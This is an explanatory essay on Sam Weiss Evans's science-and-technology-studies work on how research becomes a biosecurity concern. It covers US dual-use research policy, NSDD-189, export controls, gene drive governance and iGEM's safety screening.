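# Sam Weiss Evans on how security concerns are built into research

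## Who Sam Weiss Evans is and what the work builds on

Sam Weiss Evans studies how scientific research becomes a security matter and who gets to decide that it is one. Evans works in science and technology studies (STS), the academic study of how science, technology and society shape one another. Evans is now a senior advisor at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington. Most of Evans's work concerns biology in the United States.

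Evans accepts that in a few clear cases, such as certain experiments on listed pathogens, research is dangerous and the government watches it for that reason. For most research, though, nobody knows in advance how much harm could result, and somebody still has to decide whether to worry. Evans (2017) studies that decision in *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences*, a paper for a committee of the US National Academies. The paper is about how something becomes an "object of security concern", meaning a piece of knowledge, a material or a technology that a community has come to treat as a possible threat. Deciding what to do about the threat is a later step.

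### Career and book project

Evans studied physics and philosophy, then completed a doctorate at Oxford under Steve Rayner in 2009, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's profile *Sam Weiss Evans*. The thesis was about how the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement change their lists of what to control. Under the arrangement, they coordinate export controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. An unaltered machine can be an ordinary export one year and a security concern the next, so the thesis already dealt with a narrow version of Evans's later question.

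From 2009 to 2011, Evans held a postdoctoral post shared between Harvard's STS program and its engineering school. This began a pattern of studying scientists and engineers while working next to them. Evans then held posts at Berkeley and Tufts before returning to Harvard as a senior research fellow. Alongside these posts, Evans began judging iGEM in 2012 and later helped run parts of it. iGEM is an international student competition in synthetic biology (the design and building of organisms with new functions).

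Evans moved into government with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it on the field. According to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Sam Weiss Evans*, Evans led the commission's work on biosecurity, biosafety, standards and responsible innovation before joining the Federation. The announcement of a 2026 talk at North Carolina State University, the GES Colloquium's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*, describes three years spent building support for a new federal agency, now the subject of draft legislation. The talk was on how STS ideas had entered the agency's design and the campaign for it.

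Evans also worked on a book, spending the 2018–2019 academic year on it at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which gives its tentative title as *Is This a Threat?* It was to trace, over several centuries, how societies have come to see science and technology as security concerns, and how each way of seeing them went with a particular way of governing them. CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre where Evans was a visiting fellow that year, lists two main points. The first is that what a thing is, and whether it is a security concern, both depend on its context. The second is that decisions about governing it depend on how the people deciding picture the relation between security and everything else that drives a society. The book seems not to have come out, since neither the Federation's profile nor the 2026 announcement mentions one, so the argument has to be pieced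 together from articles, commissioned papers and talks.

### Co-production and critical security studies

The Harvard profile puts co-production "at the heart of this work". The term comes from the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, with whom Evans co-led a Harvard project on trust in science. It means that ways of knowing the world and ways of ordering society are made together, with neither coming first.

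Predictive policing is a good example. A police department feeds records of past crime into software that estimates where crime is likely next, and commanders send patrols there. Officers find more crime where they look for it, and their new records go back into the software. After a few rounds, the software's estimates and the policing have partly shaped each other. The crimes are real, but one can't first establish the facts about crime in isolation and then work out how to police.

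Matthias Leese, a security researcher in Zurich, studied such software in Germany and Switzerland and expected to find loops of this kind. Evans, Leese and Rychnovská (2020) report in *Science, technology, security* that this expectation was partly right, as Leese did find worrying tendencies. But Leese also found police officials struggling with the same questions, and they turned an invited presentation into a three-hour conversation about them. The officials were probably open partly because their departments were still running trials and had not settled how to use the software.

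Evans applies the idea to biology. On this view, when a committee decides that a line of research is a security concern, it also decides who has authority over that research, who may see the results and whose worries count. If authority had been arranged differently, the list of concerns might well have been different.

Co-production could apply to weather forecasting as well as to pathogens. The ideas specific to security come from a second field, critical security studies, which asks who defines a threat, what is to be protected, and what power comes from defining it. Scholars in this field treat security as something people do, though the word commonly refers to a condition that a country is in. To make something a security issue, a speaker has to name a threat and what needs protection from it, and other people have to accept the speaker's authority to do so. If they do, the issue tends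 to leave ordinary politics. Decisions move to small groups of experts, often in secret, and measures that would normally need a long public argument start to seem necessary.

Dagmar Rychnovská, the third author of the 2020 article, ran into this in the Czech Republic. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Czech officials and commentators began to describe websites carrying conspiracy theories and pro-Russian propaganda as weapons in an information war, and the 2015 national security strategy listed disinformation as a security issue. In this account, Russian propaganda threatened Western liberal democracy. Rychnovská and a colleague mapped the network of people whom the public had come to accept as experts on the subject. A senior Czech diplomat replied that such a map might interest Russian intelligence. When Rychnovská co-wrote a commentary against the language of war, a major liberal newspaper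 turned it down, and after a small magazine published it, some critics called its authors "useful idiots".

This account shows how questioning who counts as an expert on a threat can come to look like a threat. But it comes from one participant in the quarrel and can't establish that the critics were wrong about Russia. They may have had a better idea of the scale of the interference than Rychnovská did.

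Evans and colleagues argue for "critical collaboration", which means working inside a security community while continuing to question its assumptions. Many other scholars in critical security studies conclude that they should keep their distance from security institutions, and some reject collaboration altogether, for fear of lending respectability to policies they oppose. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think it riskier to leave these institutions without critics inside them. That view explains a good deal about Evans's career, including the years at a national security commission.

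### How US policy came to single out some research

*Dual-Use Quickscan*, an article about a screening tool for researchers, defines biosafety measures as those that aim to prevent the unintentional release of hazardous biological agents, and biosecurity measures as those that aim to prevent their intentional release. An infection caught from a laboratory spill is a biosafety failure, while the theft of a vial by a worker who wants to hurt people is a biosecurity failure. Evans's subject is mainly biosecurity, in a broad sense that includes the misuse of knowledge as well as of microbes. "Biosecurity governance" means all the processes that influence behaviour to prevent or deter the misuse of biological science and technology.

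The US government controlled knowledge on security grounds long before it worried much about biology. Evans's slides for a conference in Japan, *This is not your "father's" biosecurity* (2018), start this history with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made knowledge about nuclear weapons "born secret", or secret from the moment anyone produces it. In the 1970s officials extended export controls from physical goods to the flow of knowledge.

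Universities gained some protection on 21 September 1985, when the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials feared that the Eastern Bloc was acquiring American technology to strengthen its armies. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that a significant amount of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities or open publication.

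The directive protects "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The results of federally funded fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification, and the funding agency should decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant. If the research is not classified, officials may restrict it or its publication only where a statute provides for it.

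Under this definition, whether research counts as fundamental depends on what scientists usually do with the results, not on its subject or the harm it might do. The directive is a clear example of co-production, since it uses a social habit to set the boundary of a kind of knowledge. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that academics greeted the directive with relief. Evans notes that every later administration up to 2017 invoked it.

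NSDD-189 dealt with a rival state that wanted American technology. In 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted anthrax spores to news outlets and elected officials, and the fear shifted to terrorists with access to biology. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* recounts that, before then, the experts on biological weapons were mostly historians, policymakers and diplomats. In the following decade, lawyers, ethicists and working biologists had to take an interest too. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) write that the government first responded by officially listing the pathogens and toxins most likely to pose a threat (the "select agents") and putting a great deal of money into research on defences.

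Lists of controlled pathogens restrict who may hold a dangerous microbe, but they do much less to restrict the publication of dangerous results. In 2004 the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which popularized the phrase "dual use dilemma". The term "dual use" had until then mostly described technologies and materials, such as the goods on the Wassenaar lists. As *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out, it now came to describe research itself. The government also created an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the panel proposed a way to identify the research that most needed attention, but few scientists took much notice.

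They noticed in the autumn of 2011, when two laboratories, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, submitted papers reporting that a dangerous avian influenza virus could be made to spread between mammals. The NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general finding and withhold the details. *Science* and *Nature* would agree only if someone devised a way to get the details to public health officials and others who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting attended almost entirely by influenza researchers recommended publication in full. Some influenza researchers also declared a pause on similar experiments.

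Export controls determined the outcome, or nearly did. In March 2012 officials told the NSABB that redacting the papers would trigger export regulations, and that sharing the details selectively was not feasible. The board had looked for a compromise but now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It chose publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by a split vote for Fouchier's. By then the board, two journals, an international health body and the researchers had all had a say, and it was unclear which of them was in charge.

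The same month, the U.S. government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" (DURC), the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012). Adapting the NSABB's definition, the policy defines DURC as life science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale.

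To count, a project first had to involve at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and fall into one of seven categories of experiment, such as making the agent more harmful. The agency that funded or conducted the work then judged whether the project met the definition, weighed its risks against its benefits and drew up a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could change the design of the experiment or add security measures. If that was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to redact their publications, classify the work under NSDD-189, or withdraw funding.

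The definition is harder to apply than the lists, which are easy to use. Imperiale and Casadevall supported weighing risks against benefits, but complained that the policy gave no indication of how to quantify either. They thought journal editors and university biosafety committees were not equipped to make the judgement. Without clear guidance, though, editors often ended up making it, and they usually chose to publish.

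Dual use research includes any research that could serve harm as well as good, and the NSABB conceded in 2007 that one could argue that "virtually all life sciences research has dual use potential". DURC is the small part of it that the government chose to oversee. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, explains that a university could also review a project outside the government's lists if it found the project worrying, but federal oversight still did not apply. Evans objected in 2017 that these rules, which the government has since replaced, most recently in July 2026, gave no useful guidance on the vast majority of life science research.

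## How research comes to count as a security threat

Evans's argument has three premises. Institutions, money and politics shape what scientists study and which questions they ask about it. Whether a result is a threat depends on its context, and is usually unclear while the work is under way. Lists and fixed boundaries catch only what somebody already fears. Evans concludes that security should be considered throughout the research process and that the choice of what to treat as a threat should be open to debate, though one can accept all three premises and still doubt this conclusion.

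### Which questions scientists ask

In March 2022, researchers at a US pharmaceutical company published a warning to their colleagues. They had spent years building AI models for drug discovery, including models that predict whether a molecule is toxic, and they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola. Yet they had never considered that anyone could misuse the models until an international security conference invited them to speak about that risk. When they tried misusing the models themselves, the software generated 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX, in less than six hours.

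Evans opens *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, with this case. The models could have been misused just as easily before the invitation. But nobody had trained the researchers to think about misuse, and nobody would have rewarded them for it, so the discovery depended on a conference organiser's choice of speaker.

Money and politics affect research more directly. In *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, a 2016 essay in the same magazine, Evans points to the US Department of Defense, whose Cold War funding for work ranging from transistors to environmental monitoring strongly influenced what scientists studied. Scientists know this, and they campaign for political backing themselves, as they did for the Human Genome Project. Evans complains that they forget it when the subject turns to security. They and the security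 experts then treat science as a search for truth unconnected to the rest of society.

Few people would deny that funding affects which research gets done, but that doesn't mean it affects how dangerous a result is. A virus that spreads easily between people will do so whoever paid for the experiment. Evans can accept this, because the premise is only about which dangers people look for, and the drug discovery case supports it.

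The case gives weaker support to Evans's further claim that better education and oversight would not be enough. A single invitation changed these researchers' minds, so a compulsory talk on misuse for everyone who builds such models might have worked too. Evans answers that universities and funders reward scientists for research output, so scientists have little reason to act on such a talk. This is plausible, but one case isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

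### When a result becomes dangerous

According to Evans's 2016 essay, the US system treats knowledge as if it came in "discrete and recognizable chunks" that the state can release or withhold. This works if officials can tell which chunks are worrying, know whom to keep them from, and can do so. Officials can often meet these conditions in a weapons laboratory, but most biologists work in open laboratories with no central control, and the threat may come from an individual rather than a state.

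A published result is also only part of what someone would need to do harm. Much scientific skill is "tacit knowledge", which is hard to write down and which people learn by working alongside others who have it. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos add that organisation matters. The American, Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons programmes all ran into organisational limits, since each stage from research to production to testing needed different people in different teams. Evans therefore wants security officials to watch training, resources and intent as well as publications.

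Evans's main example is the avian influenza dispute of 2011–12. According to Evans, the federal biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) became less worried about the two papers after their authors added material on the wider epidemiology, their safety and security measures, and the benefits for public health. Evans also cites Kathleen Vogel, who studied how intelligence agencies assessed the papers. Vogel thought that one suitably trained analyst could have spent ten days visiting the laboratories and learned a good deal that was not in the manuscripts.

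The board may have changed its mind for another reason, though. Imperiale and Casadevall report that officials had by then ruled out a redacted version. A member who would have preferred one might therefore have voted for full publication. The board was still split on Fouchier's paper after the additions. The extra context may have helped, but the episode doesn't show that it removed the danger.

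Context can also make a result less worrying than it looks. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos start from much the same ideas as Evans but conclude that fears about synthetic biology are exaggerated and, more importantly, misplaced, whereas Evans concludes that far more research deserves attention. Both conclusions fit the premise that danger depends on context. Choosing between them would require knowing how often research outside the official lists turns out to be dangerous.

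Some agents, such as a deadly and highly contagious virus, are dangerous in almost any context, no matter who stores them. Evans accepts this, and the 2017 paper for the National Academies recommends following established procedures for the rare kinds of research that nearly everyone agrees are a security concern.

How much this concession weakens Evans's argument depends on whether one counts research projects or expected harm. Listed pathogens account for a tiny share of projects, but they could account for most of the expected harm, since a pandemic could kill far more people than most other misuses of biology. Evans mostly counts projects. The 2022 essay does argue that unlisted research is worrying because new threats are most likely to arise where nobody is looking, but it doesn't estimate how large those threats are.

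### What lists leave out

Evans pointed out in 2016 that the rules for dual use research of concern (DURC) left out some of the projects that had prompted officials to create the category, such as the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus. The rules also left out most work on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population and could wipe it out. Officials can add new organisms to a list, but by the time they know that one is dangerous, scientists may already have published a full description of it.

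In slides for a presentation to the NSABB, Evans (2022) also listed advantages of a narrow definition. It makes the policy clear, existing university committees can apply it, and it covers the agents and experiments that experts already know to be worrying. The drawback is that people come to think research outside the definition raises no security concerns. They learn to comply with the rules and stop being curious about what the rules miss.

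The same difficulty has a longer history in export controls. In 1976 a task force under J. Fred Bucy reported to the Pentagon on exports of American technology. Its main conclusion was that control of design and manufacturing know-how was "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority (Defense Science Board, 1976). Evans notes that the task force understood that know-how travels mostly through long contact between people and much less through shipments of goods. Yet it accepted export controls as a way to stop that movement, even though they work best on separate, clearly definable things that can be withheld from others. Evans thinks this mismatch explains much of the trouble the United States has had in controlling knowledge.

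Some of that trouble concerns "deemed exports". If someone in the United States passes controlled technical information to a foreign national, the government treats it as an export, even though nothing has left the country. The rules covered information for the "use" of controlled equipment, which they defined as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. According to *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (Evans 2019), the department's inspector general proposed in 2004 to change "and" to "and/or". A university would then have needed a licence for every foreign student whose work involved any one of the six activities, even if the student only operated the equipment. The department received 310 replies, most of them objecting that the change would cover too many routine activities, and it dropped the proposal.

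Evans also describes how the Wassenaar states came to control quantum cryptography, after Britain proposed doing so in 2004. The technology gives two people a secret key, and in theory they can tell if anyone has intercepted it. Despite its name, it doesn't encrypt their messages. They do that separately, with a simple method that was already public. The states therefore classed the technology as cryptography, because the key was the only part they could hope to control.

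The entry included no technical parameters, such as speed or distance, because the technology was still young and precise parameters would have given an adversary information about it. Negotiation and worries about giving information away shaped the entry more than the technical details of the product did.

More detailed lists don't solve the problem, because each added condition lets more things through. In Evans's analogy, a list that controls "blocks" covers every block, while a list of blocks that are red, square or less than two metres long misses many. But a very broad list also covers things that nobody can control in practice.

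The comparison between export control and biology has limits. In export control, "dual use" usually referred to civilian and military uses, not to good and bad ones, as a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Limits of Dual Use* points out. An export official can ask whether a foreign army would want a product, but a biosecurity reviewer has to imagine what an unknown person might do with a finding. Those possible uses are harder to list, but also harder to judge without a list.

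This is why some researchers want clearer categories. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels for pathogen data, based on how much the data could help an AI model acquire dangerous capabilities. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues object that DURC policies rely on people to decide whether they can "reasonably" anticipate that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. Because this standard is so vague, two committees may treat the same experiment differently, and scientists waste time arguing about which rules apply. A general duty to be curious about security would give reviewers even less guidance.

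But Bloomfield and colleagues still face this problem. They define each restricted level by what an AI system can reasonably be expected to learn from the data, and leave the objective rules to later technical documents. Their levels also assume that information about how a virus behaves is especially useful for building a dangerous model. They acknowledge that some models already manage with genetic sequences alone, and that further progress of this kind would force them to revise the scheme, so they want an expert board to review it regularly. Regular review answers Evans better than a fixed list would, but it still depends on somebody noticing what the list is missing.

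### Two readings of "all research is dual use"

Evans sees two ways to interpret the NSABB's concession that virtually all life science research could be dual use. One is that the label is too broad to be useful, so the government needs a narrower one. The other is that security belongs in every part of the research process. The government chose a narrower label, and Evans thinks the second interpretation has had far too little attention.

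If everything is dual use, however, an overseer can't tell where to look first. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that a terrorist can turn a car into a bomb and a murderer can use a kitchen knife. They conclude that the term itself is the problem, because it doesn't identify the research that needs more scrutiny.

Evans has two replies. The first, which Evans proposed to the NSABB in 2022, is to add a broad policy to the narrow one, so that reviewers would still begin with the known dangers. The second is to ask which capabilities would be a concern before asking which technologies could provide them, as Evans advised the Commerce Department. This gives an overseer somewhere to start, and it could catch a new organism that does a familiar kind of harm. But a list of worrying capabilities, though more general than a list of technologies, still covers only what somebody already fears.

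The 2017 paper tests the narrow approach on eight principles that the NSABB published in 2007 for communicating dual use research.

| NSABB principle | Evans's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Open sharing has produced a steady stream of benefits for health, food, the environment and the economy. | This assumes a straight line from research to benefits, which is not how innovation works. |
| 2–3. Science relies on communication, so restrictions should be rare. | This treats research as free of politics. In practice universities also hold back results in order to patent them. |
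| 4. Where communication poses a security risk, the next step is to weigh risks against benefits. | This favours technical answers over political ones, and universities and even intelligence agencies struggle to do the analysis. |
| 5–6. There are many options between publishing everything and nothing, and communication begins long before publication. | These are right, but institutions have no routine way of acting on them. |
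| 7–8. Scientists should guard against public misunderstanding and maintain public trust. | This treats the public as uniform, fearful and ignorant, when people may be questioning who has the authority to decide. |

Evans then offers six replacements, which are about how to decide whether research is a concern:

1. Life science has brought great benefits, but it has also helped to kill people and destroy things, both by accident and on purpose. It isn't always clear at any stage which outcome is likely.
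2. In the rare cases where there is broad agreement that research is a security concern, people should follow the established procedures.
3. For every line of research that scientists pursue, there are many that they don't. Culture, economics, politics and technology all affect the choice.
4. Communities are better placed than individuals to judge how worrying research is. Life scientists and the intelligence community in particular should build up trust and share expertise.
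5. Public debate about security is not a crisis of trust in science. It is a chance to learn how people want to consent to a technology, share out liability and place their trust in institutions.
6. Researchers will take part only if their training includes these questions from the beginning and their mentors take them seriously.

Evans writes that these principles reflect how scientists and security experts work in practice. That fairly describes the points about uncertain outcomes and the choice of research, but most of the others are recommendations. The preference for communities needs particular support, because the influenza researchers who recommended publishing both papers in full were also a community. Evans would presumably reply that this community was too narrow. But then much depends on who belongs to the community, and the 2017 paper gives most prominence to scientists and intelligence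 officials, who are also a narrow group.

### Who should decide

By 2022 Evans wanted to include a wider group: people who have gained less from past research and often suffered more of its harms. The 2022 essay asks whose security and liberty the system protects and whose it undermines. A philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell took up this point in *Boundaries for Biosecurity*, a reply to the 2016 essay. Defenders of risky influenza research say that it will save lives, and the philosopher answers that every funding decision already favours some lives over others. For example, Americans lose as many years of life to suicide or to migraines as to HIV/AIDS, yet funding for these conditions differs more than a hundredfold.

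In *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024) reach a similar view without relying on STS. A pandemic that began in an American laboratory could do the most damage in poorer countries, which would also wait longest for any resulting vaccine or drug. They argue that people in those countries should help to shape American rules, on the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. They also see a conflict of interest in how the White House science office sought comments on new rules in 2023. It invited everyone to reply but said it particularly wanted to hear from the institutions and researchers that the rules would cover.

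Evans applies the argument about who decides to NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that protects fundamental research. Evans's 2017 paper calls for replacing it with a statement that scientists and the state are jointly responsible for working out what is a security concern, with some mechanism to help them do it. The 2022 essay would also include industry and civil society, and describes the result as a forum for continuing discussion rather than an invitation to more regulation. Evans thinks the directive has lasted because universities and government negotiated it as equals, and wants any new agreement to be negotiated the same way.

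Scientists have some reason to be wary of this, because they would be exchanging the fairly firm boundary that NSDD-189 gives them for only a voice in a forum. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (2022), Nicholas Evans, Selgelid and Simpson accept that censorship may be justifiable where research could have catastrophic uses, but warn that regulators may then use crude cost-benefit reasoning to justify excessive control. If scientists gave up NSDD-189, they would need some other protection against that.

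Open debate can also spread dangerous information, since it is hard to discuss a threat in detail without describing it. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Noyce and colleagues, who wanted to show that scientists might one day be able to synthesise smallpox. Their publication may have made this easier, and they had other ways to warn policymakers. The drug discovery paper that Evans uses as an example was also a public warning about a danger few people had thought of.

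In the 2019 advice, Evans recommends that the committee on emerging technology explain publicly how it decides what is a concern, while keeping particular decisions secret where necessary. Its predecessor had never published its method. Publishing the method would allow a good deal of debate at little risk. But it is hard to judge a method without seeing how it is applied to real cases, and those cases contain the dangerous details.

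Co-production is the idea that knowledge and social order take shape together. If it is true, it is true of every arrangement, including the select agent list, NSDD-189 and whatever Evans would put in their place. It can therefore show that the present boundaries are a human choice, but not that they are a bad one. Evans and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that values such as justice and democracy are ambiguous and hard to turn into concrete instructions. In the slides for the 2017 paper *Constructing New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences*, Evans says that it can be useful to treat science as separate from society in some cases and as part of it in others.

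To argue from co-production to the policy, Evans needs to show that serious dangers lie outside the lists and that researchers can spot them without undue burden. Evans has the least evidence on how large that burden would be. Justifying the inclusion of the public also requires a claim about democracy, like the one Eyal and colleagues make. In 2022, Evans told the NSABB that nobody yet knows what kinds of oversight work well for dual use research in general, and that institutions should be free to experiment and learn from one another.

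## Making security a routine part of research

An institution that wants to look beyond the official lists needs a way to handle research that fits none of its categories. Evans's main example is the gene drive. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive. Some researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The DURC rules mostly didn't cover this work because it requires no pathogen or toxin, even though an accidental release could change an ecosystem.

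### Gene drives as anomalies

Evans and Palmer (2017), in *Anomaly handling and the politics of gene drives*, call such a case an "anomaly". They take the word from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who defined it as "an element that does not fit a given set or series". Whether something is an anomaly therefore depends on the set it is compared with. American biotechnology rules have focused on products since 1986, while European rules pay more attention to the process of genetic modification, so a gene drive may fit one system and not the other.

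Evans and Palmer describe nine ways of handling an anomaly.

| Strategy | Gene drive example |
|---|---|
| Deny that it is an anomaly | Some people point out that gene drives already occur in nature, or that wild populations may quickly evolve resistance to them. |
| Modify the rules | In 2016 a National Academies committee proposed ecological risk assessment, which US regulators already use for toxic substances. |
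| Modify the anomaly | Researchers are designing "daisy drives", which spread only locally, and "reversal drives", which overwrite an earlier drive. |
| Modify both | iGEM set special conditions for gene drives, which affect both what student teams may do and how they present it. |
| Defer | Some scientists want researchers to register gene drive experiments in advance, so that legislators and the public have time to debate them. |
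| Divert attention | The Tata Trusts gave $35 million for research centres in San Diego. The description of their ethics programme never asked whether the work was a good idea. |
| Manage a model of it | Officials may decide on a release by consulting ecological models, because long-term measurement is slow and expensive. |
| Eliminate it | In 2016, 157 non-governmental organisations called for a global moratorium. |
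| Change the whole system | A harmful accidental release might lead governments to rethink academic freedom. Worries about genetic engineering in the 1970s produced today's laboratory biosafety system. |

Some of these examples are weaker than others. The one about diversion relies on a university's description of a grant. The one about models is a prediction, although Evans and Palmer support it with a case from the Chesapeake Bay. There, a model indicated that new policies had cut pollution, but measurements showed no clear trend.

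The choice of strategy also affects who has authority. In 2015 it was unclear whether American regulators would treat a gene drive in a rodent as an animal drug, which would put the Food and Drug Administration in charge, or treat the rodent itself as a pesticide, which would put the Environmental Protection Agency in charge. The National Academies committee found that university biosafety committees might lack the expertise to review gene drives, and recommended that funders and universities make sure those committees acquired it. That would strengthen the existing committees, whereas a new agency would have taken work away from them.

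The organisations that wanted a moratorium took their case to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which aims to conserve species and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. A ban would have given the convention more power over scientists and their funders, but its members agreed only to urge caution and better risk assessment. Daisy drives could shift power to local communities, since the people of an island could decide whether to use a drive that would never spread beyond it.

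Evans and Palmer show convincingly that these technical choices are also political, but their scheme gives no way to tell whether a particular choice is right. Experiments are needed to find out whether mosquitoes will evolve resistance fast enough to stop a gene drive. If they will, a regulator who leaves gene drives alone has made a sound decision, and calling it "denial" is unfair.

### How iGEM built its checks

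In 2010, 128 teams entered the iGEM student competition, and its organisers had no systematic way to find out which genetic sequences the teams were using or whether their projects could do harm. Evans and colleagues describe what changed over the following decade. Evans became a judge in 2012 and later joined the Safety and Security Committee. Evans also co-chaired the Human Practices Committee, which encourages students to think about the social side of their projects.

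After several "near misses" in the early 2010s, biosafety and security specialists persuaded iGEM's organisers that they needed a proper system. iGEM worked with researchers at MIT to build a screening programme. In *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs*, McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues (2014) reported its results from the 2013 competition and argued that stronger safety rules would widen the range of projects iGEM could accept.

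The rules became steadily stricter. By 2019, according to iGEM's *Safety and Security Hub* (2019), every team had to submit a safety form in June and a final version in September. Teams also had to check in before acquiring or using any organism or part not on a "White List" of approved ones. iGEM could disqualify teams that did not comply. Evans notes that no other part of the organisation knew as much about the teams, or had as much power over them, as the one responsible for safety and security.

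iGEM also changed what it looked for. It had compared the teams' genetic sequences with those of known pathogens, but this raised false alarms and missed worrying work that had nothing to do with known pathogens. Evans, Beal and colleagues, in *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance*, the preprint of a 2020 article in *Science*, report that iGEM therefore moved to screening by function, which means asking what a sequence does.

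A team from the University of Minnesota tested the system in 2016. In *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive*, a report for the news site STAT, Swetlitz (2016) describes how the students read a paper on gene drives and decided to build a reversal drive as a safeguard. They downloaded the sequence of a gene drive, cut it in half and ordered the pieces from a company that gives free DNA to iGEM teams. Their precautions included using a strain of yeast that can't survive without nutrients from the laboratory. After trouble with contaminated equipment and a fridge that wasn't cold enough, they had joined only two of the reversal drive's three pieces and had not assembled the gene drive. Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive expert at MIT, said the project was not dangerous.

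iGEM still counts it as a near miss. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, explain that the team used no listed pathogens, no parts from pathogens and no exotic species, so nothing triggered closer scrutiny. A professional reviewer read the team's safety form and didn't flag it. The university's biosafety office had no reporting rule for gene drives and didn't know about the project. iGEM's safety committee had expected to have several years to write a policy, but the students presented their work less than a year after a key paper had shown that such a drive worked in yeast.

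The accounts disagree about whether iGEM knew of the project in advance. Millett and colleagues write that iGEM didn't realise what the team was doing until the students arrived to present. But Kenneth Oye, a co-chair of the safety committee who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Swetlitz in 2016 that officials had known beforehand, because teams describe their work on a public wiki. Esvelt, who advised the committee, remembered people at a 2015 meeting agreeing to allow no gene drives at iGEM, while Oye remembered only an exploratory discussion. If Oye is right that officials knew beforehand, iGEM's main failure was not telling the students what it expected of them, which better screening would not have fixed.

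Evans and Piers Millett, iGEM's head of safety and security, wrote the first draft of a gene drive policy. Evans recalls writing it at a conference in Cambridge after the competition, but according to the 2022 paper, which Evans co-wrote, it was written at the competition. The committee had finalised the policy by February 2017. Under iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2017), no team may work on gene drives without a special exception. To get one, a team must show that the project is safe, follow published laboratory safeguards and discuss its plans with experts on a conference call. Like all iGEM teams, it must also never release anything into the environment.

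Evans later called this the first such policy in the world. The *Science* preprint describes it as "one of the first", which is safer, since iGEM's reading list for the policy includes Dutch, German and British official documents on gene drives. iGEM may well have been early in turning such advice into requirements for teams.

Under the policy, three teams in 2017 and three more in 2018 declared gene drive projects that turned out not to be gene drives. Millett and colleagues see this as a limitation of defining a gene drive by its function. But the 2017 wording also covered the cutting enzyme Cas9 whenever a team put it into the genome of a sexually reproducing organism. Some of the teams had inserted such an enzyme at random places in the genome, where it can't act as a drive. The committee excluded those cases in its next definition, and no team declared a gene drive project after that.

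No iGEM team did gene drive research between the Minnesota project and the 2022 paper. Millett and colleagues suggest that the strict requirements, the paperwork and the early warnings may have discouraged teams. That may be good for safety, but it counts against the hope that stricter rules would widen the range of acceptable projects.

iGEM's safety programme is still running. The Public Health Agency of Canada reports in *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026) that more than 400 teams competed in 2025 and that competitors must assess the dual-use potential of their projects. The agency's biosecurity centre sits on the safety committee, which writes policies, reviews safety forms and disciplines teams.

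### Treating governance as an experiment

*Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, a *Science* article by Evans, Beal and colleagues, offers iGEM as a model for a more general approach. Its 18 authors come from universities, companies and government bodies. They complain that institutions keep trying new ways of governing biology but rarely evaluate or compare them. They propose treating each attempt as an experiment, whose designers state their assumptions about science, authority and security and turn them into hypotheses. The designers should also look for cases the system handles badly, including near misses, and share what they learn.

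Their main example of a missed opportunity is outreach by the FBI. About ten years earlier, the bureau's Biological Countermeasures Unit had begun building relationships with universities, companies and amateur "community labs". Edward You, the agent in charge, assumed that biology differs from nuclear technology because pathogens exist in nature and people can make them without large facilities or state backing. He concluded that oversight should be just as dispersed and rely on cooperation, and told one audience of scientists, "we're here to help. Really. And we need you!"

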